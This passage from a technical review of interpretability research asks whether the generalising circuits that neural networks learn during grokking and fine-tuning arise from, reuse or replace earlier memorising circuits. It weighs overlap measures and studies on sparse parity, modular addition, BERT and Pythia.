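neurons whenever this number is positive. For example, if memorisation needs 400 of 512 neurons and generalisation needs 200, they share at least 88, for a containment of 0.44. This minimum assumes that training avoids sharing wherever it can. If the two circuits took their neurons at random, the expected containment would be 0.78. A researcher who found 0.78 might think that most of the later circuit came from the earlier one, when the network was simply too small for anything else to be likely. In a network with 4,096 neurons, circuits of the same sizes could avoid each other completely, and the expected containment would be only 0.10.

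*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* suggests that training may overwrite old circuits once circuits begin to fill the available weights. In the small models it covers, though, large circuits mostly survived to the end of training. Capacity also depends on more than the number of neurons. In the networks Dmitry described, each frequency in the addition algorithm takes up two dimensions of the embedding, the list of numbers that represents an input. The width of the embedding therefore limits how many frequencies the network can learn. One network had room for 12 frequencies but learned only 5, so networks don't necessarily reach this limit.

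A researcher could test whether limited capacity explains a high overlap by repeating the comparison in wider networks. Containment should fall towards the new, lower chance level if separate circuits share neurons only because they lack room, but stay well above it if the later circuit depends on neurons from the earlier one. However, Song and Ye found that width also changes how fast networks memorise and generalise, so the wider network may not go through the same phases.

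### What each account predicts

The table gives what each account predicts for the overlap and for the neurons' functions. "Overlap" here means containment, because the later circuit may be much smaller than the earlier one.

| Account | First and last checkpoints | Neighbouring checkpoints | Function of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | High | High | Broadens gradually, for example from one stored answer to many |
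| Parallel circuits | Near chance in a wide network, higher in a small one | High if the takeover is slow, low if it is sudden | Stays the same while the neuron's influence grows or fades |
| Reuse | Intermediate | High or intermediate | Stays the same in the neurons that remain, while others join or leave |
| Overwriting | High | High | Changes to a different function |
| Gradual handover | Low | High | Stays the same until another neuron takes it over |

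These predictions assume that the early checkpoint comes before the generalising circuit starts to matter. They also describe pure cases, and one network could easily combine several.

Overlap can't distinguish compression from overwriting, since both should produce high values in each column. It also can't reliably distinguish a gradual handover from a slow takeover by a parallel circuit. In a small network, parallel circuits can also look like reuse, because both produce intermediate overlap.

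Reuse and an unfinished handover also look alike at first. In the example with 10% replacement, the overlap is 53% after six steps, which a researcher could mistake for a circuit that had kept half its neurons. More checkpoints would distinguish the two, because the overlap stops falling under reuse once only the retained neurons are left, but keeps falling in a handover.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) used overlap to judge how the later circuit arose, then checked what the parts did. They compared attention heads in three language models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The models had to choose between a fact they had learned and a contradictory statement in the prompt. The researchers decided in advance that a Jaccard index above 0.6 would mean tuning had adjusted the same heads, and one below 0.3 would mean it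 had brought in largely new ones. The three models scored 0.60, 0.74 and 0.82, so the lowest was at the threshold, not above it. The connections between parts overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61.

The overlap of heads alone would also have been consistent with overwriting. Pandere and colleagues therefore scored each head from −1, if it favoured the learned fact, to +1, if it favoured the prompt. Only two or three heads per model changed sign, so most of the shared heads still had the same function. This makes their conclusion that tuning adjusted an existing circuit much more convincing than the overlap alone would.

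Their thresholds wouldn't suit a circuit that shrinks as the network generalises. In the earlier example, the late circuit would count as new under the rule, even though all 8 of its neurons came from the 400 early ones.

### What overlap can still contribute

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, argue that overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits share a mechanism. They studied circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, made up of attention heads and whole layers of neurons. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They then measured the Jaccard overlap between the circuits and ran each one on the other tasks, because if two tasks use the same mechanism, the circuit for one should also work for the other.

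Overlap predicted how well the circuits transferred, with a correlation of 0.86. Hanna and colleagues considered this unsurprising at the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common should fail on each other's tasks and identical circuits should succeed. Between the extremes, overlap predicted transfer much less well. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

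One reason for the difference is that the category circuit was much larger, so it was more likely to contain what another task needed. The Jaccard index can't reflect this because it is the same in both directions. Another reason is that some parts matter far more than others. The connection from the input to the first layer of neurons is often essential, so a circuit without it may fail even if it matches another circuit almost everywhere else. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each part by its importance. Overlap between connections was also less affected by parts that many tasks use. Unrelated tasks had an overlap of about 0.25 when the researchers counted heads and layers, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 when they counted connections.

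Later work has followed their advice to test circuits directly. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that models before and after instruction tuning shared about 64% to 66% of their most important connections. It does not treat this overlap as direct evidence of shared function, and it also tests whether one model's circuit works in the other.

Hanna and colleagues compared tasks in one finished network rather than phases of training, and they didn't compare individual neurons. But their argument applies at least as strongly to questions about a circuit's origin. Two circuits that work the same way may have arisen separately, and a circuit can work quite differently from the earlier one it grew out of, so other tests are needed to tell whether the later circuit came from the earlier one.

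Overlap is most useful for testing a definite claim about it, such as the stronger form of the compression account, in which the later circuit is made largely from the earlier one's neurons. Containment near chance in a wide network is strong evidence against that claim, provided the selected sets are accurate and the early checkpoint was taken when the memorising circuit was at full strength. A gradual handover could still connect the two circuits, but the later one would not be made from the original neurons.

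High overlap is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how often the other accounts would produce it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that compression would produce containment above 0.8 in 80% of cases, while parallel circuits would produce it in 10% of wide networks and 40% of narrow ones. Finding containment above 0.8 would then multiply the odds of compression over parallel circuits by eight in a wide network, but only by two in a narrow one. If overwriting would also produce it 80% of the time, the odds of compression over overwriting wouldn't change.

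## What did the comparisons find in small networks that memorise first?

Two studies of small networks seem to reach opposite conclusions. In one, a few neurons take over from the rest of the network as it generalises, while in the other, the memorising neurons themselves become generalising ones. Both conclusions rest on indirect evidence, because neither study measured the overlap between the early and late circuits. A third, well-known study tracked the generalising algorithm through training but did not examine which neurons implemented it.

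### A handful of neurons takes over

Merrill and colleagues trained their 1,000-neuron network on 1,000 examples of sparse parity, in which only three of the 40 inputs matter. They did five training runs, each with a new random seed and new examples. At each stage, they used their ranking by incoming weights to find the smallest number of neurons that could reproduce all the network's predictions.

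Each network fitted its training examples while its test accuracy stayed near chance. Test accuracy then jumped to 100% as the number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude. The final subnetwork had 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two.

Two simple designs could explain these sizes. Three inputs of +1 or −1 have 2³ = 8 combinations, and a separate neuron can detect each one. For example, a neuron that outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2 when this is positive, and zero otherwise, is active only when all three inputs are +1. The output layer then needs only a positive weight for each neuron whose combination has a product of +1 and a negative weight for each of the others. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a version with 6 neurons and speculated that their networks learn variants of these two designs. A 4-neuron design also exists, but it did not appear in any of the runs.

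To see where the final neurons came from, the researchers compared them at earlier points in training with two other groups: all the remaining neurons, and a random group of the same size as the final one. The three groups had similar average norms until slightly before test accuracy rose. The final neurons' average norm then grew rapidly, while those of the other groups slowly shrank.

Merrill and colleagues also ran each group of neurons alone and measured how often its test predictions matched the full network's. As test accuracy rose, the final neurons' predictions came to match the full network's completely, while the remaining neurons' predictions matched less often than before. The results were consistent in networks with weaker weight decay and on a task with four relevant inputs instead of three.

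Merrill and colleagues saw this as competition between the dense early subnetwork and the sparse later one. An illustration's caption calls the two "largely disjoint", meaning that they share few neurons. The most direct support is a plot of individual neurons' norms. The neurons that dominated when training accuracy first passed 98% grew slightly and then died out. The paper describes the final neurons as inactive during memorisation, after which their norms grew rapidly.

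### Were the early and late sets really disjoint?

These curves don't show how many neurons the two sets share. With sets of such different sizes, "largely disjoint" could be true even if the later circuit came entirely from neurons in the earlier one. If the early set contained 500 of the 1,000 neurons, including all 6 final ones, the Jaccard index would be 0.012. Containment, the share of final neurons that are also in the early set, would be 1, but chance alone would give 0.5, so we would need several runs to establish much.

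The average norms suggest that the early and final sets may well share neurons. If the final neurons had roughly average norms during memorisation, many of them probably ranked in the middle, and a dense early set could easily include them. Norms that size are also hard to reconcile with calling these neurons inactive at that time. Perhaps they looked inactive because the plot of individual neurons shows them alongside the dominant early neurons, whose norms were much larger than average.

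The agreement test doesn't show whether the 6 final neurons contributed to memorisation either. If the early network depends on hundreds of neurons, no 6 of them could reproduce its predictions alone, and the other 994 would do almost as well as the full network. Both results would be the same whether or not the final 6 contributed.

The same networks could provide a better test. The five runs have 34 final neurons in total. If the early sets contained half of each network's neurons, about 17 of the 34 would fall in them by chance, give or take 3. It would be strong evidence that new neurons had taken over if only 5 did, or that the later circuit came mostly from neurons the early network had used if 30 did.

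The early circuit may also do more than memorise. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition and modular division. Before grokking, test accuracy on division was near zero, but on addition it matched the share of test pairs that appeared in the training set in reverse order. The network had apparently learned that order does not matter in addition before it learned to add. A later circuit could reuse this knowledge, but the experiment did not compare neurons to test whether one did.

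Later work has confirmed that networks often become sparser as they grok, but it has not confirmed where the surviving neurons come from. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, used the same parity task and pruning measure on networks with added mechanisms modelled on the brain, running each configuration 20 times. Several configurations ended with subnetworks of 6 to 11 neurons, though one ended with 24.

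One of Leon's mechanisms kept only the largest 35% of the incoming connections, and another regulated how often each neuron fired. Some configurations with both mechanisms reached perfect test accuracy by about epoch 17, while two that regulated firing but kept every connection took until epochs 62 and 66. Enforced sparsity therefore seems to shorten the delay, but this could happen whether the sparse circuit grows out of the dense one or replaces it. Leon also reports Jaccard values, but they compare the neurons active on different inputs in a finished network, not at different checkpoints.

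*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses a task from the physics of magnets, reports that many neurons became inactive during grokking, between epochs 10,000 and 17,000. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), by contrast, the percentage of inactive neurons fell during generalisation. That paper also describes earlier findings, in which the norms of small sets of neurons grew rapidly, as a dense subnetwork being "converted" to a sparse one. Conversion would give the later circuit a quite different origin than "disjoint" subnetworks would, but norm curves are compatible with both.

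Merrill and colleagues thought norm growth probably causes the takeover, but *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) disputes this. Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its signal over many independent directions. In an experiment that controlled the norm, the paper found that a fall in this entropy was a more immediate cause of the delay's end than norm growth. If that is right, the growth of the final neurons may be a side effect of the change.

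### Neurons that turn from memorising to generalising

Doshi and colleagues made memorisation easier to measure by giving some training examples random wrong answers. A network can learn these answers only by memorising them, so how often it reproduces them measures memorisation, even while it generalises on other examples. Their standard network had 500 hidden neurons and learned addition modulo 97 from half of the 9,409 possible pairs. In the main experiments, 35% of the training answers were wrong.

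Without regularisation, the network reproduced the wrong training answers and was also nearly 100% accurate on the test pairs. Its neurons fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group on the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which measures how wave-like a neuron's weights are. Removing the low-scoring neurons erased the memorised wrong answers, so training accuracy fell towards 65%, the share of training answers that were right. Doshi and colleagues concluded that the network had assigned memorisation and generalisation to "distinct and independent sub-networks".

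Regularisation changed this division in two ways. With strong weight decay, the network gave the true answers even for training examples with wrong labels, and the low-scoring neurons almost disappeared. Dropout had a similar effect. BatchNorm, which standardises each neuron's activation across a batch of examples and then multiplies it by a learned weight, kept the low-scoring neurons but gave them smaller weights than the high-scoring ones. Doshi and colleagues conclude that weight decay and dropout convert memorising neurons into generalising ones, while BatchNorm reduces the memorising neurons' output.

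Most of the evidence for conversion comes from comparing separate finished networks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one network trained without weight decay has 200 neurons with a low IPR and another trained with weight decay has 20. This difference doesn't show that 180 neurons in the second network used to memorise, because they may have gone straight to waves from their random starting weights, which also have a low IPR.

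One comparison is much stronger because it uses a single network, trained only on correct labels, before and after grokking. The neurons' scores shift from low to high. If, say, 95% of the neurons scored low before and 90% scored high afterwards, at least 85% must have gone from low to high. The network had already fitted its training data before the shift, so some of the neurons that changed had probably helped to memorise it. This is better evidence of shared neurons than the parity study provides, but Doshi and colleagues did not track each neuron by its position or test which ones memorisation had depended on.

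Their networks are also well suited to a direct test. With wrong labels and regularisation, test accuracy rises in a first stage, while the network still gives the memorised wrong answers, and the network unlearns those answers in a second stage. Between the two stages, a researcher could list the low-scoring neurons, then check at the end of training whether each had become wave-like or inactive.

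### Is conversion growth or overwriting?

Even if neurons do convert, the later circuit may not have grown out of what they had stored. Suppose a neuron helps the network memorise that 40 + 50 is 12, when the right answer is 90. The rule for addition can't be a simplified form of that wrong answer, so if the neuron later helps to add, training has overwritten this part of its function. Growth is more plausible with correct labels, because the memorised answers agree with the rule on every training example, so the weights that store them could already contain a weak version of the waves.

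A third possibility is that one neuron holds both solutions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found evidence of this in networks trained on modular addition with some wrong labels. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its outgoing weights, kept that frequency in both its incoming and outgoing weights, and removed the rest. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network had almost perfect test accuracy. A second network, built from what they had removed, mainly reproduced the wrong labels.

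When Liu and Lu selected whole neurons, keeping only those that contributed most to generalisation, test accuracy improved far less than it did with filtering. They concluded that the rule is spread across many neurons that are also involved in memorisation. In such a network, one component of a neuron's weights could grow while the other faded. This would look like conversion, but it would fit the parallel-circuit account, with both circuits sharing the same neurons.

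Liu and Lu also report that wide networks have separate sets of neurons for generalising and memorising. This separation follows largely from how they chose the sets. They ranked all the neurons once, then took the generalising set from the top and the memorising set from the bottom. If the best generalising set is the top 30% and the bottom 40% are enough to reproduce the wrong labels, the two sets can't overlap, even if every neuron contributes to both behaviours. They made this comparison at the end of training, so it doesn't measure overlap between phases.

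These results cast doubt on whether the two subnetworks in the earlier study were independent. Test accuracy there was already close to 100% before Doshi and colleagues removed any neurons, so small contributions from the low-scoring ones could easily have gone unnoticed. For example, their appendix indicates that when weight decay was weak or absent, the low-scoring neurons also cancelled unwanted terms in the wave-like neurons' output. Removing the low-scoring neurons affected the test loss but barely changed accuracy.

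### The algorithm strengthens before test accuracy moves

Nanda and colleagues followed the generalising algorithm itself. They wrote the addition network's logits for every pair of inputs *a* and *b* as a sum of waves, then used the five key frequencies of the finished network to define two measures:

restricted loss = loss when only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies remain

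excluded loss = loss on the training examples when only the waves at the key frequencies are missing

Restricted loss measures how well the generalising algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss measures how well the network answers its training examples without that algorithm. This relies on the assumption that memorised answers are spread over all 56 frequencies, so that losing five of them does little damage. Nanda and colleagues used the two measures to date the three phases of training.

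| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The middle phase is the most informative because training loss stayed low while excluded loss rose, which means the network was relying more and more on the waves for examples it had already memorised. The sum of the network's squared weights fell smoothly during this phase and then sharply during cleanup. This pattern fits the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues. Networks trained without regularisation didn't grok.

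This evidence is about Fourier components, not neurons. Both losses depend on the total strength of each wave in the logits, so they can stay the same even if different neurons start producing the waves.

Counting shared neurons wouldn't help much in this network because it has little spare capacity. In the finished network, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activation for 433 of the 512 neurons. If these 433 were the late set and the early set contained 400 neurons, the two sets would share at least 321. Containment, the fraction of early neurons also in the late set, could only lie between 0.80 and 1, and chance would give 0.85.

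Restricted loss also gives a weaker early warning on some tasks. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapted the measure to a task in which a network decides whether two numbers are both odd or both even, rather than one of each. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a less steady path. It splits the logits into a memorising component and a generalising component, then divides the generalising component into blocks, each one a kind of pattern that the task's symmetry allows. In 20 runs, a block that could not solve the task dominated for most of the delay. In the typical run, the right block overtook it only in the last stretch, after which the memorising component disappeared and test accuracy finished its jump. A long delay can therefore contain an intermediate structure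 that is mostly absent from the final circuit, and comparing one early checkpoint with one late checkpoint would miss it.

### Why the studies differ

Much of the contrast between takeover and conversion probably comes from how many neurons each task needs. The parity network needs only 6 or 8 of its 1,000 neurons, and under weight decay every other neuron adds to the penalty without improving the answer. In the addition network that Doshi and colleagues studied, the known solution becomes exact only as the number of neurons grows. Each neuron produces some unwanted terms along with the useful one, and averaging over *N* neurons leaves an error of roughly 1/√*N*, which is about 4% for 500 neurons and 41% for 6. A memorising neuron that becomes wave-like therefore improves the addition network's answer, whereas an extra converted neuron would be redundant in the parity network.

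Spare capacity matters for the same reason. The parity network had room for two circuits that shared no neurons, unless the early one used more than 992. For addition, Doshi and colleagues varied the width from 500 to 10,000 neurons and found that the number needed for generalisation grew more slowly than the width. Wider addition networks therefore have a larger share of spare neurons, and separate circuits may be more common in them.

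The type of regularisation also affects what happens to the memorising neurons. The clearest example is the results with weight decay and BatchNorm, because the task was the same. Weight decay almost eliminated the memorising neurons from the finished network, while BatchNorm left them in place but reduced their influence.

Finally, different selection methods can classify the same change differently. Suppose a neuron switches from storing answers to carrying a wave while its weights stay large. Ranking by norm, as Merrill and colleagues did, would select it at both checkpoints and count it as shared. Selecting by high IPR would include it only at the later checkpoint. Under BatchNorm, selecting by IPR can instead miss a change, because a neuron can lose its influence while its IPR stays the same.

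### Have later studies followed individual neurons?

The closest study is by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained networks with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, which has 11 possible frequencies. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequencies compete within each neuron until only one is left.

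In the starting weights, the size of each wave and how well its phases match determine which frequency comes to dominate. A wave's phase is the amount by which it is shifted, and the phases match when the outgoing wave's phase is twice the incoming wave's, as it is in a trained neuron. He et al. proved, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequency with the largest initial size and the smallest mismatch grows exponentially faster than the others.

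This follows single neurons through training, which the earlier studies did not do. But the main experiments trained on all possible pairs, so those networks had no unseen examples and could not grok. For networks that do grok, He and colleagues describe three stages. The network first memorises through a disturbed version of the same competition. Weight decay then prunes the leftover noise and finally refines the waves.

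If this account is right, the neurons that carry the rule were already developing their waves during memorisation, and most of them would appear in both the early and late sets. That would be much closer to growth or reuse than to replacement by new neurons. It would still be unclear whether the early waves helped store the training answers or only developed alongside them.

In other theories, too, the same neurons change roles. Leon summarises work by Rubin and colleagues (2024), in which some neurons switch abruptly from a general state to one specialised for the task. In modular addition, the specialised neurons carry waves. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proposes that training begins with "lazy learning", after which neurons learn features independently and then begin to influence one another. During lazy learning, the hidden neurons'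 weights stay close to their random starting values, and the output layer does most of the fitting. Almost any neuron can contribute to memorisation at this stage, so the early set would be large and would overlap heavily with the later set by chance.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measures compression more directly, but in a whole weight matrix. It tracks effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions the matrix uses. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank of the input weights fell by an average of 60% in 29 transformers that grokked, and by 15% to 23% in seven that only memorised. Six of these seven had weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3. The other had weight decay of 1.0, but its effective rank fell by only 15%, so strong weight decay alone doesn't guarantee the larger fall. A lower rank doesn't require fewer neurons, though, because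 hundreds of neurons can share a few frequencies, as they do in the addition network.

None of these later studies reports how many neurons the memorising and generalising circuits share, so the claim that the early and late circuits in the parity network are largely disjoint remains untested. The studies do support the finding that grokking networks simplify, and the work on modular addition makes it more plausible that individual neurons switch from memorising to generalising.

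## What did they find in language models?

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen tested in BERT whether a generalising circuit competes with an earlier one and takes over, as Merrill and colleagues had proposed for the parity network. They compared attention heads instead of neurons, and their results suggest that the later circuit kept some of the earlier heads and added others. Most other studies of language models compare two behaviours of the same model, or track a circuit that never changes from memorising to generalising, so they provide less direct evidence about where a generalising circuit comes from.

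### BERT learns a shortcut first

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another. A model can do well on MNLI by answering yes when the two sentences share most of their words. The HANS dataset contains sentence pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" has the same words as "The president advised the doctor" but doesn't imply it.

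BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences levelled off early in fine-tuning, while its accuracy on HANS started to rise much later, as the model learned to handle exceptions to the shortcut. This resembles grokking, but BERT's early circuit doesn't memorise its training examples, because the shortcut also works on ordinary sentences the model has never seen.

If competing subnetworks caused the delay, the subnetworks that generalise should share few parts with those that don't. To check this, the researchers pruned the finished model to half of its parts using 12 random seeds, and to 30% of its parts, also using 12 seeds. The smaller subnetworks stayed reasonably accurate on ordinary sentences but failed almost completely on HANS. The larger ones handled some HANS sentences, and which ones depended on the seed. One subnetwork got 41.4% right when subject and object had changed places, but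 18.0% for pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Another scored 19.5% and 50.2% on the same two types.

Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork of both sizes. BERT has 144 heads, so 12 random subnetworks that each kept 30% of them would share an average of only

144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.000077 heads.

This baseline is far too easy to beat because it treats 12 prunings of the same model as unrelated draws. Any consistent method will keep selecting the heads BERT depends on most.

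The comparison between phases is more informative. When Bhaskar and colleagues pruned the checkpoint from just before HANS accuracy began to rise, they found the same nine heads, so the later subnetworks kept these heads from the earlier ones. But we can't tell how much the two circuits overlap overall. A subnetwork with half of BERT's parts has roughly 70 heads, and the paper doesn't report how many of the other 60 or so were also in the earlier subnetworks.

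The competing-subnetworks account also predicts that the smallest faithful subnetwork will shrink as the model generalises, as it did in the parity network. In BERT, the smallest subnetwork that was faithful on HANS grew instead. At the end of training, no subnetwork with less than 70% of the model's parts generalised as well as the full model. One likely reason is that the shortcut still gives the right answer for most training examples, so fine-tuning puts little pressure on the model to drop it. In the parity network, the rule makes every memorised answer unnecessary.

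This growth is good evidence against a sparse circuit taking over, but it also makes the shared heads less surprising. A late circuit with 70% of the model's parts would contain about 70% of any earlier circuit by chance.

### What happens without the shared heads?

Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the "heuristic core". Removing some of them made BERT much worse at sentences where the shortcut fails. If the heads only applied the shortcut, removing them should have made BERT better at these sentences. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on ordinary sentences and on four types of HANS sentence.

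| Heads removed | Ordinary | Subject and object swapped | Added phrase, as in "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
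| All three of these | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |

Removing a head from outside the core changed each of these figures by less than one percentage point on average. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the heads BERT adds later use the core's output to compute something more complex. They also said that removing three heads together did more damage than the sum of the three separate losses. That is true for the first two types of HANS sentence, though only by a few points. For sentences with "if", the combined loss was 12.9 points, smaller than the 21.1-point sum of the separate losses.

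The heads in the core also differ in their effects. Three heads in the lower layers account for most of the damage. Removing head 11 in layer 8 improved accuracy on all four types, so that head seems to hinder generalisation. A head's presence in every subnetwork therefore doesn't mean that it contributes to the later ability.

Still, the ablations are stronger evidence than the overlap. They show that the later ability depends on heads that were in use before it appeared, so the two circuits probably share some parts. The results best fit reuse, in which the later circuit keeps some of the earlier heads and adds others.

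The researchers repeated the work on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and on GPT-2. In RoBERTa, 11 heads appeared in all the subnetworks and also before generalisation. Removing them had smaller effects than in BERT, but in the same direction. The GPT-2 result was less clear. The model generalised poorly, scoring 47.4% on the one difficult sentence type the researchers could use, and removing single shared heads raised this score by up to 10 points or lowered it by up to 13. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with seven billion parameters or more may generalise differently.

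### Are the shared heads important for everything?

The nine heads might have appeared both early and late because BERT uses them for almost any task. The paper's second experiment provides some support for this. It used QQP, a dataset in which the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Eight heads appeared in every QQP subnetwork, and five of them were also among the nine for MNLI. Randomly chosen sets of eight and nine heads would share only 0.5 heads on average.

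QQP is a related task, though, because it also rewards a word-overlap shortcut, which fails for pairs such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?" Two of the heads that mattered most for HANS also mattered most for such questions. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may already have detected repeated words before fine-tuning, but they leave this for future work. They cite a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, who found that the circuits a fine-tuned model uses to track entities existed before fine-tuning.

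The heads' attention patterns partly support this reply. Four of the nine MNLI heads connect words that appear in both sentences. Others attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker between the sentences, which could be useful for almost any task. Removing any one of the nine lowered the score on ordinary sentences by at most 2.3 points. This is evidence that they aren't essential to every task, although other heads might have compensated.

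If the reply is right, it weakens the case that one circuit grew into the other during fine-tuning. The shared heads would have come from BERT's original training, and both solutions would have used them to find repeated words. The shortcut relies on finding these words, and the correct method must find them to check whether they have changed places. Two circuits that developed separately could therefore easily share these heads.

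A task that doesn't involve comparing sentences would make a better control. For example, researchers could fine-tune the same original model to judge whether a review is positive, then check whether the nine heads appear in the resulting subnetworks too.

### Wrong answers built on correct reasoning

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence between circuits in small transformers they trained from scratch. One task was to add two four-digit numbers, and 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples had wrong answers. The other was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires finding Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. Some of the training answers for this task were wrong too.

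These networks went through the two phases in the opposite order to grokking. They learned the rule first and correctly answered even the training examples with wrong labels. The addition network started to memorise the wrong labels only after about 5,000 steps.

Even then, the network continued to compute the right answers before replacing them with the memorised ones. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show what the network would predict from them. On additions with wrong labels, the second-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

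Du and colleagues compared the two circuits by selecting connections between attention heads and whole layers of neurons. They describe the overlap as substantial, and the generalising circuit was often a subset of the memorising one. On the addition task, however, the memorising circuit contained a very large share of the network's connections, so almost any other circuit would have been mostly inside it.

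An intervention gave better evidence. If the network had just stored a wrong answer to the question about Adam, it wouldn't need to identify Drew, the intermediate person. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate person's name from the activations, then removed the directions that the classifiers relied on. This substantially reduced the probability of the memorised answers, although it did more harm to correct answers on unseen questions. Memorisation therefore used an intermediate result of the general method.

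Du and colleagues also compared individual neurons in the addition network at step 1,000 and at the end of training. They put each neuron's earlier activation into the finished network and measured how much this weakened a memorised answer. The most influential neurons mostly kept their earlier pattern of activity, but changed on particular examples. One was usually active when the sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, which is 7,564, its activation fell from 2.07 at step 1,000 to 0.18 after the network had memorised the wrong answer 6,108.

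This study is one of the few that follow the same neurons from one training phase to the next. It doesn't give an overlap figure because the researchers did not select a set of neurons at each checkpoint. The result also may not apply to grokking. A network that already has a rule can store a wrong answer as a small exception to it, but a network that has only a table of stored answers can't learn a rule that way.

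### Does another study contradict this?

*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the two behaviours involve "distinct neuron subsets". The team studied GPT-2 models trained from scratch and a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2. By "neurons" they mean the individual numbers in the representation that each layer passes to the next, not the hidden units inside a layer.

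In one task, the model learned to add four numbers, but if the last two were one of ten special pairs, the training answer was a meaningless code instead of the sum. They stopped training when the model sometimes gave the code for these pairs and sometimes the true sum. Then they looked for nearly identical inputs that led to different behaviours, for example two inputs that differed only in the order of the first two numbers. For each neuron, they calculated the average difference in activation between the two behaviours. The differences were small in the early layers and larger in the later ones.

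Shifting the neurons most strongly related to the behaviour could switch GPT-2 between memorising and generalising. On the addition task, its answer changed from the code to the sum in 70.3% of cases and from the sum to the code in 67.6%. These neurons affect which answer the model gives, but this does not show that each behaviour has its own set of neurons. Huang, Fu and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their correlation with the behaviour, ignoring its sign. A neuron that is positively correlated with memorising is equally negatively correlated with generalising, so the ranking is the same for both. The intervention moves the same neurons up for one behaviour and down for the other. The researchers did not measure the overlap between a memorising set and a generalising set.

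The comparison with random shifts is also weak. In Llama, random shifts never produced the intended behaviour, but they turned every output into something other than the code or the sum. This shows that large random changes break the model, but it doesn't show that only the chosen neurons could have steered it.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Du and colleagues' networks, memorised answers appeared mainly in the later layers, after the network had begun to compute the correct answer. The differences that Huang, Fu and colleagues found were also largest in later layers. Both results would make sense if memorisation and generalisation shared most of their computation and separated near the output.

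Du and colleagues compare neurons at two checkpoints. The other comparisons in both studies are between behaviours, not phases of training, so they can't show how either circuit arose.

### Heads change while the algorithm stays the same

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* follows circuits across many checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and measures how stable their attention heads and whole layers of neurons are. In the same model as the head that stopped copying names partway through training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", also lost its function. This happened towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer was gaining that function.

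To check whether the algorithm for indirect object identification had changed too, the researchers measured how much each of its steps contributed to the answer. For each step, they removed the heads that perform it and divided the effect by the effect of removing every head that could have contributed to that step. Once the circuit had formed, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer.

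This measure selects heads by what they do at each checkpoint, so it could stay the same even if training had replaced every head. It therefore complements overlap, which depends only on whether the heads are the same. The researchers did not establish why functions move between heads, but they suggest that the self-repair seen after ablation may play a part.

Circuits generally became more similar to the final one as training continued. Those in larger models tended to keep more of the same parts between checkpoints, while those in the two smallest models fluctuated more. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" changed considerably even late in training.

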